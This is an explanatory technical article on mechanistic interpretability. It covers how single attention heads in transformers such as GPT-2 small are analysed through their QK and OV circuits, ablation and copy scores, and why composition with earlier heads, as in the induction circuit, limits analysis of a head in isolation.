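# The limits of analyzing single attention heads in isolation from the heads they compose with

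## Attention heads and the study of one head at a time

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, that moves information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is still a standard test case, has 144 heads, and larger models have many more. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, often study one head at a time. A head is small enough to write down in full, since four matrices of weights (numbers learned in training) specify nearly everything about it. But a head takes its input from the components before it, and the components after it can use, alter or cancel its output. A researcher who knew everything about one head's weights might therefore still not know what the head does in the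 model.

### The residual stream

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 entries. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and the sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Twelve layers follow. Each contains twelve attention heads and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that processes every position separately, so that only the heads carry information between positions. No component overwrites the stream. Each computes a vector from it and adds that vector back in, and the final stream at any position is therefore a plain sum:

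final stream = embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its method of analysis on this sum. Attention code usually stacks the results of a layer's heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. The paper splits that matrix into one block per head and shows that the same result is a sum of separate terms, one from each head. The heads in a layer therefore work in parallel. What a head adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component adds something that cancels it.

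The model multiplies the final stream by an unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, every logit is also a sum of one contribution per component.

Layer normalization complicates this picture. Before a head or MLP reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread and applies fixed learned weights. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighboring matrices. The division can't be folded in because the divisor depends on the whole vector, and hence on every component that has contributed to it. Removing one head's output therefore changes the divisor, which rescales every other component's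 contribution. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this change too large to ignore.

### One head, step by step

The computation inside a head of GPT-2 small runs as follows, where x_i is the normalized stream at position i.

1. The head multiplies x_i by three matrices, each with 64 rows and 768 columns. The results are a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i, each with 64 entries.
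2. For position i, it takes the dot product of q_i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and divides by 8, the square root of 64. These are the attention scores.
3. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.
4. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O with 768 rows and 64 columns, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

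Substituting the first step into the others makes the queries, keys and values vanish from the equations (small bias terms aside, which one can absorb into the matrices):

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / 8

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

An attention head's weights act only through two matrices, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. If the attention weights A_ij are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input, which is why so much of the mathematics of single heads is tractable.

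The four original matrices have no separate meaning. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K leaves each score, and so each logit, unchanged. A lemma in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows more generally that multiplying the query side by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and the key side by the matching inverse has no effect on the scores, because the two cancel in the product. The same holds for W_V and W_O.

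This matters in practice because some common measures of a head's importance depend on the separate factors. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled the paired matrices of trained models without changing their predictions, then ranked the heads by gradient size, which measures how steeply the model's error responds to small changes in a head's weights. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, a median of one of the top three heads stayed in the top three after rescaling. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, pruning by the two rankings removed partly different heads from the same sentiment classifier, and the pruned versions reached 50.92% and 94.84% accuracy. Because the ranking can change this much while the model's behavior stays the same, it is not evidence of what the heads do.

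Many models newer than GPT-2 use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score then contains W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K, where R(Δ) is a rotation set by the distance Δ between the two positions, so a head has a separate QK matrix for each distance. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that this restricts the changes to W_Q and W_K that preserve the scores to rotations and rescalings within separate two-dimensional planes. Rotary encoding does not change the OV circuit.

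W_OV is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because its input passes through a value vector of 64 entries. The head can therefore read at most 64 of the stream's 768 independent directions at any position it attends to, and everything it writes lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. The rank of W_QK is also at most 64. Elhage and colleagues observe that two heads with subspaces this small can easily write to separate parts of the stream and never interact.

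### Reading weights and attention patterns

Researchers usually study a head on its own by reading its weights, looking at its attention pattern, or removing its output to see what changes.

Reading the weights requires no text at all. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, give this as its main attraction, since findings from a particular task depend on the inputs that someone chose for it. Bento's study tests how far such a reading can go. For each head in four models with rotary encoding, from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, Bento computed a number ρ from W_Q and W_K:

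ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖²

Here Δ runs over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A head with ρ near zero scores tokens by their content, and distance has almost no effect on the scores. Bento then compared ρ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head. After a pattern A B ... A, an induction head attends to B and raises the logit of B as the next token. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads of each model all fell within the lowest 7% to 30% of ρ values.

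Although ρ involves no text, it provides a good deal of information. It narrows the search for induction heads but cannot identify them on its own, because many heads with low ρ do something else. Bento accepts this, describing ρ as a measure of capacity rather than use and explaining that the correlation is imperfect because induction takes more than one head. Bento also calls a low ρ necessary for induction, but a correlation in four models cannot establish that.

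A head's weights don't fully show what it does in a model, because they determine how it responds to any vector, while other components determine which vectors it receives. This hardly matters in the first layer, where the residual stream holds only embeddings and one can in principle tabulate the head's response to every pair of tokens. By the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, the stream also holds the outputs of 108 earlier heads and nine MLPs, any of which may contribute to the head's queries, keys or values. This effect is known as composition.

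Researchers describe what the stream holds in terms of features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the vectors it computes while processing text) that represents a recognizable property of the input or upcoming output. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) give a simple family of examples, in which one feature represents the presence of some property X at a token, another represents X at the previous token, and a third pushes the model to produce X next.

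The second method is to run the model on texts and plot the weights A_ij. These plots are easy to misread. When no token matches a head's query, the head often attends to a default token, such as the first in the text. The plot then shows strong attention even though the head moves almost no information. Elhage and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the norm of the value vector at the attended position.

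An attention plot can show correctly where a head attends without showing why, because the reason may lie in another head's output. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing attention patterns, describes such a case in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Nothing about the two tokens explains the link. The researchers traced it to an earlier head, which had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". The later head, which tends to link places that do not belong together, responded to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

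*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats weights and attention patterns as sources of hypotheses, which need a causal test such as ablation.

### Removing a head's output

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something else and observing the change in the model's predictions. It needs a task with a measurable right answer, and much of the work on attention heads uses indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In this task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averaged a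 difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, and its mean probability was 49%.

The result of replacing a head's output depends on what the researcher replaces it with. Suppose a head writes a vector that carries both the information that a name comes next and the information that the name is Mary.

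| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Both pieces of information disappear |
| Mean | The head's average output over similar sentences with other names | "A name comes next" remains, "Mary" disappears |
| Resample | The head's output on one other text | Whatever that text produced takes their place, perhaps "Alice" |

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation for their main experiments because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and the results were noisy. They instead replaced head outputs with averages from sentences that used the same templates but three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the task requires. Rushing and Nanda mostly used resample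 ablation, with replacement outputs from unrelated text. They also show that zero ablation can mislead, using one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Zero ablating this head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been pushing that logit up. Only the final layer normalization comes after the head, and removing the head's output shrank the normalization's divisor, which enlarged the other components' contributions.

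An ablation measures a head's total effect, which is the change in the output once every later component has recomputed its contribution. The direct effect is the part of a logit that comes straight from the head's output. To calculate it, one applies the final normalization to the head's term in the final sum and takes the dot product with the token's unembedding vector. Either effect can be larger than the other. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because changes elsewhere in the network (self-repair) make up the other 0.3. Conversely, a head might write nothing in the direction of the correct name, "Mary", and so have a direct effect of zero, but ablating it would still badly damage the prediction if a later head needs its output to find the name.

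Neither number reveals which route an effect takes. For that Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen connections. To test whether head h affects the query of a later head r in the Mary sentence, they would:

1. run the model on the Mary sentence and on a copy with three random names, and store all activations;
2. run the Mary sentence again with every head frozen at its stored output, except that h takes its output from the copy, and record the query that r would now compute;
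3. run the Mary sentence once more with this recorded query in r, and let everything after r respond normally.

If the preference for "Mary" drops, the route from h to r's query matters. If the receiver is instead the final residual stream, the method estimates h's direct effect on the logits. This estimate can differ from the dot product above because Wang and colleagues freeze the other heads but let the MLPs recompute, so they count routes through MLPs as direct.

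Researchers can use path patching to assemble a circuit, a set of components and connections said to carry out a particular behavior. (The "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" of a single head are an older and narrower use of the word.) To find out what a circuit can do by itself, Wang and colleagues mean-ablate every head outside it and run what remains. A single head also counts as a circuit under this procedure, but a severely limited one, because it could work only with the embeddings, what the MLPs compute from them, and the average outputs of the other heads.

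## What a head's value-output map shows by itself

The raw entries of W_OV can't be interpreted directly, because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. To learn from the matrix what a head writes, researchers first have to translate it into other terms, usually the model's vocabulary.

### The map as a table of tokens

Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and W_U the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. The product

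W_U W_OV W_E

is a table with a column for each token the head might attend to and a row for each token the model might predict. The entry for source token s and output token t is the amount that full attention to s adds to the logit of t. This holds on two conditions (layer normalization aside). The stream at s must contain only the embedding of s, and the head's output must go straight to the logits.

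Both conditions hold in a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, where Elhage and colleagues first read such tables. Most heads raised the logits of the token they attended to and its close variants. Some specialized in words that the tokenizer splits only when no space precedes them. For example, "Ralph" is one token after a space, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". At the fragment "R", such a head attends back to the whole-word token and raises the logit of "alph".

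Even in this one-layer model, where no head reads another's output, the table needs careful reading. A head that attends to "keep" and supports both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also support "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because its output depends on the source token "keep" and is the same whether the head attends from "in" or from "at". An entry near zero is also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero because another head attends to the same token and does the same job, so one head's weights can depend on what the others learned.

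### Tests for copying

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look for summary numbers. Copying is the easiest behavior to summarize. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. If M is the token table and λ is a positive real number, v describes a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. Elhage and colleagues found mostly positive eigenvalues in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and they classed those 10 heads as copying. The calculation takes little compute because W_OV has rank at most 64, so the table has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

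A head can pass the test even if some tokens lower their own logits. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the table with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, but its lower right entry is −1, so the second token lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not as proof.

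Wang and colleagues used a more direct test on the IOI task. Path patching had already picked out three heads in GPT-2 small that push the correct name up, which they called name mover heads. To find out whether these heads copy names in general, they:

1. took the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP;
2. multiplied it by the head's W_OV, as though the head attended to that name and nothing else;
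3. applied the final layer normalization and the unembedding to obtain logits;
4. checked whether the name was among the five highest.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name mover heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored under 20%. Two other heads, called negative name mover heads, make the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of W_OV for these heads and ran the same test. They scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

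These wide margins establish that the heads copy names, or copy them with the sign reversed, but they don't explain how the model solves the task. A name mover head would copy "John" as readily as "Mary". It outputs "Mary" because it attends to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and W_OV doesn't account for that preference. A high copy score also doesn't identify which heads matter. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) applied a similar test to every head in GPT-2 small. They recovered the known name movers and found 25 more heads with similar maps that earlier circuit studies had not reported.

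### Relations other than copying

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, extends the idea to 20 relations, such as country to capital or adjective to comparative. For each relation they collected pairs of tokens, such as "France" and "Paris". A head's score is the share of pairs for which the second token ranks near the top of the first token's column in the table (within the top 10 for most relations and models). Heads scoring at least 15% count as implementing the relation. To check that this threshold was high enough, they scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. No random matrix passed in five of the six models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

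Elhelo and Geva then compared the scores with what heads write when the model runs on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". In one version, they forced each head to attend only to the subject's position, which tested how well the embedding substitutes for the residual stream that the head actually reads there. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of 19 relations. It was lower for work to location (0.44), product by company (0.46) and word to last letter (0.67). When heads could attend freely, the correlation for last letters fell to 0.36. In Pythia 12B, the correlation for plain copying fell from 0.89 to 0.60. The token alone is therefore often a good guide to what a head will write, but less so when the head also attends to other positions.

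They also tested the model after removing the highest-scoring heads. Removing Pythia 12B's country-to-capital heads reduced its accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to 0%. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%, and accuracy on control tasks for other relations did not fall. This is good evidence that the scores identify heads the model depends on. But the procedure could remove as many as 150 heads at once, so the contribution of any single head remains unknown.

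A list of relations chosen in advance will miss functions that nobody thought to include. To find such functions in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose embeddings each head's map magnifies most and listed the map's top five outputs for each token. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern, and it found one in 62% of heads. One head mapped units of time to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o agreed with human judges about whether a pattern existed.

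### Singular vectors

Another way to read W_OV starts from the directions it treats most strongly. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W_OV = Σ_i ω_i o_i v_iᵀ

Each piece reads the stream along a direction v_i, multiplies the result by a strength ω_i and writes it along a direction o_i. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this form to interpret heads in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The v_i are perpendicular to one another, and so are the o_i, which gives a formula for the size of what the head writes after full attention to a vector x:

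size = √( Σ_i ω_i² (v_i · x)² )

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this formula to treat the v_i as gates, because a token that matches none of the strong v_i adds almost nothing through the head, however much attention it gets.

Researchers can describe a write direction o_i in words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and listing the tokens with the highest scores, an approach that Yamagiwa and colleagues credit to Millidge and Black (2022). *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies it to heads that favor a fact the model has learned over a competing answer in the prompt. The two GPT-2 heads it singles out, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, are the same two that Wang and colleagues had named negative name movers. The two descriptions are compatible because a head that lowers the logit of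 whatever it attends to will suppress the correct name in one task and, in the other, a false answer that the model might have copied from the prompt.

It is less certain that a singular vector corresponds to a single feature the model uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) proved that the two match under certain conditions, but only for W_QK. Their proof relies on training that rewards a head for attending when one feature is present at the query and another at the key, and it does not carry over to W_OV. Singular vectors are also perpendicular to one another, so they can match several features at once only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. Interventions provide better evidence for W_OV. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that scaling or swapping individual W_OV directions controlled whether a model predicted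 "he" or "she".

Cho and colleagues automatically labeled the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head of layer 11, the two strongest read directions were labeled "references to Christmas and related holiday concepts" and "the concepts of pumpkin spice and Halloween celebrations". The labels predicted which texts activate these directions with F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.143. Many other vectors scored zero. Cho and colleagues warn against reading much into the high scores, because automatic labeling also produces plausible descriptions of random directions. Labeling also requires running the model on text, which removes part of the appeal of analyzing weights alone.

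### What the map leaves open

Much of a head's effect depends on factors outside W_OV. For example, suppose the residual stream has four dimensions and a head's W_OV has rank one. The head reads along r = (1, 0, 1, 0) and writes along w = (0, 1, 0, 0), so when it attends fully to a vector x, it writes (r · x) w.

| Stream at the attended position | Contents | r · x | The head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
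| The token alone | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1w |
| After an earlier head adds (0, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 3 | 3w |
| After an earlier head adds (0, 0, −1, 0) instead | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0 | nothing |

All three rows use the same token and the same value-output map. A table built from embeddings contains only the first row. In the second row, two thirds of the output comes from what another head supplied.

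In the second row, the effect of the head's output depends on what reads it. A later component that reads along (0, 1, 0, 0) receives 3, while one that reads along (0, 0, 0, 1) receives nothing from the head. If the unembedding also does not read the second dimension, the head has no direct effect on any logit. The output also scales with the attention weight, so at a weight of 0.1 the head writes 0.3w.

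Vocabulary readings rely on assumptions about a head's input and about what reads its output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, identifies their main limitation as the assumption that the model's inner states lie in the same vector space as its output vocabulary. A head in the middle of a model may write a signal that only later heads use. The unembedding will still return a list of top tokens for that signal, but the list may mean little. Oskin (2026) gives an example in *Legible-by-Construction*. A small conventional transformer completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". When Oskin projected its MLP outputs onto the vocabulary, they gave recognizable groups, such as superlatives and negative words. The attention heads promoted incoherent tokens, with "worst" beyond rank 44,000. This is one prompt in one small model, and it doesn't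 overturn the broader results of Elhelo and Geva, but it shows that a head's output need not be legible as tokens.

One remedy is to use features instead of tokens. Let f_s be the direction of a feature at the attended position, and f_t the direction of a feature at the position the head writes to. Then f_tᵀ W_OV f_s measures how strongly the head writes along f_t when it reads f_s. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) multiply this number by the attention weight and the two features' activations to get a head's contribution on a given text. This method accounts for what the stream contains at that depth, but it requires training sparse autoencoders at every layer and running the model.

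### Two heads that copy

In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues examined two heads whose OV circuits do nearly the same thing. The first is an induction head for poetry. In one poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though ordinary induction would require "gleam" to have appeared earlier, and it had not. The strongest query-side feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the strongest key-side feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit turned "the current token is a line break" into "say a line break", just as in literal induction, so the head's specialization in poetry comes entirely from its QK circuit.

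Kamath and colleagues found the second head, the answer selection head, by asking the model multiple-choice questions, such as when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. An "about to answer" feature at the query matched a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of the right option, and the head copied that option's label to the output. Luger and colleagues later found that in ordinary text the head attends to many kinds of relevant content, including in sentiment classification and dialogues. The OV circuit copied in every case, and the variety came from the QK circuit, where the key weights bring together features that all mark something as relevant but are almost perpendicular in the residual stream.

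This head copies the content of the residual stream at the attended position, which need not be the token there. According to Kamath and colleagues, earlier processing has already moved the label "B" onto the tokens of "1945", and the head copies it from there. A copy score computed from the embedding of "1945" would correctly classify the head as copying but predict the wrong output.

Copying is common, but other heads have distinctive OV circuits. Kamath and colleagues found heads in the same model that map "small" to "large" when the task is to name an opposite. They also found two sets of heads that help the model determine whether a banana is yellow. One set attends to "banana" when the stated color fits and writes features for plausible properties, while the other attends when the color doesn't fit and writes features for discordant statements. W_OV distinguishes the two sets, but the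 QK circuit still determines which one acts.

### Shared and gated values

In GPT-2, every head has its own value matrix. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory, but each has its own query and output matrices. Inkling 2 Mini, a November 2026 model listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, has 24 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each group has three query heads.

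Heads a, b and c in one group share W_V, so their maps are W_O^a W_V, W_O^b W_V and W_O^c W_V. All three read the same subspace of the stream, and none can respond to a direction that W_V discards. They can still write different things, or the same thing with opposite signs. In the Llama-3.1 models, which use grouped queries, Elhelo and Geva found that heads in a group often implement the same relation or its suppressed version. Similar maps within a group therefore partly reflect the architecture and are weak evidence that one job requires several heads. The heads can also attend to different positions, since their queries differ.

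Gating is a more serious complication. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, inserted a gate between the value and output matrices, with settings between 0 and 1 computed from the stream at the position that is attending. The head's effective map at position i becomes

W_O diag(g_i) W_V

where diag(g_i) multiplies each entry of the averaged value vector by its own gate. If one number gates the whole head, the map keeps its shape and only its strength varies. With a separate gate for each entry, directions can drop in and out from one position to the next, and a single W_OV no longer describes the head. The gates Qiu and colleagues trained were mostly near zero, with an average of 0.116 in the version with separate entries. Many of the late-2026 models in Raschka's gallery have gated attention, so the tidy separation between where a head attends and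 what it writes holds less well for them than for GPT-2.

### First-layer heads and late heads

The token table is most reliable where its assumptions are closest to true. For a first-layer head, which reads only embeddings, the input side is nearly exact, but the output side is less reliable because every later component can read what the head writes. The reverse is true of a late head that writes to the logits. The unembedding is the right way to read its output, since few later components can alter it, but its input has already passed through most of the model.

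Elhelo and Geva's results only partly fit this. GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, and in 20% to 60% of heads in the early layers, where Elhelo and Geva suspect that heads compute general-purpose features for later use. But the rate was just as low in the last layers, which closeness to the logits would not predict.

The name mover heads, in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0), are a favorable case because they write directly to the logits and the names they copy are still recognizable after nine or ten layers of processing. After using the copy score to establish what these heads write, Wang and colleagues studied their queries rather than their values, to find which earlier heads direct them to the right name.

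## How earlier heads determine what a later head does

A name mover head copies whichever name it attends to, so something in its input must make it attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Earlier heads have written to that input, and algebra shows where their output can enter a later head's computation.

### The four terms of an attention score

Consider a model with two layers, one attention head in each, and no MLPs. The earlier head has attention pattern A1 and value-output map W_OV1. The later head has pattern A2 and matrices W_QK2 and W_OV2. If x_i is the starting value of the residual stream at position i, the earlier head adds

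u_i = Σ_k A1_ik W_OV1 x_k

and the later head reads x_i + u_i. If the divisor in layer normalization is constant, the later head's attention score is

score2(i, j) = (x_i + u_i)ᵀ W_QK2 (x_j + u_j) / 8

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, each divided by 8.

| Term | What it compares | Name |
|---|---|---|
| x_iᵀ W_QK2 x_j | The original contents of both positions | No composition |
| u_iᵀ W_QK2 x_j | The earlier head's output at i with the original content of j | Q-composition |
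| x_iᵀ W_QK2 u_j | The original content of i with the earlier head's output at j | K-composition |
| u_iᵀ W_QK2 u_j | The earlier head's outputs at both positions | Q- and K-composition together |

The names come from Elhage and colleagues. In Q-composition an earlier head's output enters a later head's query, and in K-composition it enters the key. Written out in full, the K-composition term is

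Σ_k A1_jk x_iᵀ (W_QK2 W_OV1) x_k / 8

which involves a third position, k. The later head can therefore attend to position j because of a token at k, even if nothing about the token at j explains it. The matrix that makes the comparison is the product W_QK2 W_OV1, which neither head contains by itself.

The four terms add up in the score but not in the attention weight, because the softmax exponentiates the score. Suppose that a position competes with 99 others whose scores are all 0. A Q-composition term of 3 or a K-composition term of 3 would alone give it a weight of 0.17. Together they give it a weight of 0.80, so it makes little sense to ask what share of that attention each term supplied.

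The number of terms in a head's attention score grows quickly with depth. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small reads a sum of 118 vectors (the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs), so its score for one pair of positions has 118 × 118 = 13,924 terms. Many may be negligible, since heads can write to separate parts of the stream, but the later head's weights alone are not enough to tell which ones matter.

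### Virtual attention heads

The earlier head's output can also enter the later head's values, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition. The later head's output at position i is

output2(i) = Σ_j A2_ij W_OV2 (x_j + u_j)

Substituting the definition of u_j and collecting terms gives

output2(i) = Σ_j A2_ij W_OV2 x_j + Σ_k (A2 A1)_ik (W_OV2 W_OV1) x_k

The second sum has the same form as the output of a single head, with attention pattern A2 A1 and value-output map W_OV2 W_OV1. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Its pattern is a matrix product, so the weight from i to k is the sum, over intermediate positions j, of the weight from i to j times the weight from j to k. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is one reason they often see heads that attend to the previous token but not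 heads that attend two tokens back.

V-composition is easier to analyze than Q- or K-composition because it combines two movements of information into one. The result, called a virtual head, has its own attention pattern and its own map. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, which no single virtual head can represent. Virtual heads are difficult to study because there are so many of them. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 9,504 pairs and 380,160 triples in which every head is in a different layer.

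To find out whether virtual heads matter, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model several times with its attention patterns frozen:

1. They replaced every head's output with zero, so that only the direct path from embedding to unembedding remained, but saved what each head would have written.
2. They ran the model again with those saved outputs in place. Each had been computed from embeddings alone, so this run included the heads' individual effects but no V-composition.
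3. They compared the loss (the model's prediction error) with that of the full model. The difference is what the virtual heads contribute.

Virtual heads contributed little. Freezing the attention patterns keeps all effects of Q- and K-composition in place, so the result doesn't measure those effects. Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

Real transformers also have an MLP between one attention layer and the next. Its output is a nonlinear function of the sum of u_i and everything else at position i, so it doesn't separate into one term per earlier head. An earlier head can influence a later one directly or through an MLP. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed the IOI task well after they removed any single MLP except the first, but could not do it after they removed all the later MLPs at once. Their path patching lets MLPs recompute,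 so some of the connections between heads described below may run through MLPs whose role they did not study.

### The induction circuit

The standard example of K-composition is the induction circuit, which pairs an induction head with an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, illustrate this circuit's behavior with the text "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", which a model should continue with "Susie".

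Suppose the words and the full stop are one token each, and the residual stream has two separate parts, one for the current token and one that starts empty. The circuit then works as follows.

1. At "Susie", the previous-token head attends to "Granny" and copies it into the empty part of the stream. The stream at "Susie" now holds "I am Susie" and "the token before me was Granny".
2. The previous-token head does the same everywhere else, so "comes" receives "the token before me was Susie", and so on.
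3. At the final "Granny", the induction head forms its query from the current token. It forms its keys from the part that the previous-token head filled in. The query "Granny" matches one key, the key at "Susie".
4. If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, "Susie" receives a weight of 0.98 among the eight positions.
5. The induction head's OV circuit copies the current token at the attended position, which raises the logit of "Susie".

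Without the previous-token head, the part of the stream that supplies the keys would be empty at every position. All eight scores would be 0, so the induction head would give each token an equal weight of 0.125. A token table made from embeddings and W_QK2 would contain only zeros, and a researcher who had only that table might conclude that the head ignores content.

A researcher couldn't work out the behavior by studying W_QK2 and W_OV2 more closely either. Those matrices specify that the head compares the current token with whatever is in the second part of the stream, then copies the token at the best match. The resulting behavior depends on the earlier head. In the table below, the later head has the same weights in every row.

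| The earlier head copies from | At the final "Granny", the later head attends to | It raises the logit of |
|---|---|---|
| The previous token | "Susie" | "Susie" |
| The token two back | "comes" | "comes" |
| The current token | Both occurrences of "Granny" | "Granny" |

Only the first row is induction.

Theory supports the need for an earlier layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that in the pattern A B ... A, the token B and the second A start out with no information in common. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer needs to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve the task. Two layers are also enough for matching longer contexts. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs a model with two heads in the first layer and one in the second that finds earlier positions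 preceded by the same k tokens, for any k.

### Evidence from trained models

Researchers also looked for this circuit in trained models, since a construction shows only what a model could do. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer attention-only model and described the induction heads as "totally reliant" on a previous-token head. To check the weights, they applied their eigenvalue test for copying to the K-composition term and found strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected if the term matches identical tokens. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

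Gonon and colleagues trained models of 2 to 32 layers on sequences of random vectors. The last vector in each sequence is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model has to predict the vector that came right after that earlier one. Memorizing pairs can't help, because every sequence is new. Every model that solved the task had previous-token heads and, in a later layer, induction heads. Both kinds of head appeared during training just as the loss dropped sharply.

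The role of a previous-token head is easy to miss if one measures only its direct effect on the output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an experiment on a two-layer model that had learned an induction task. The researchers removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%. By the end of training, the first-layer heads mattered only through how the second layer used their output.

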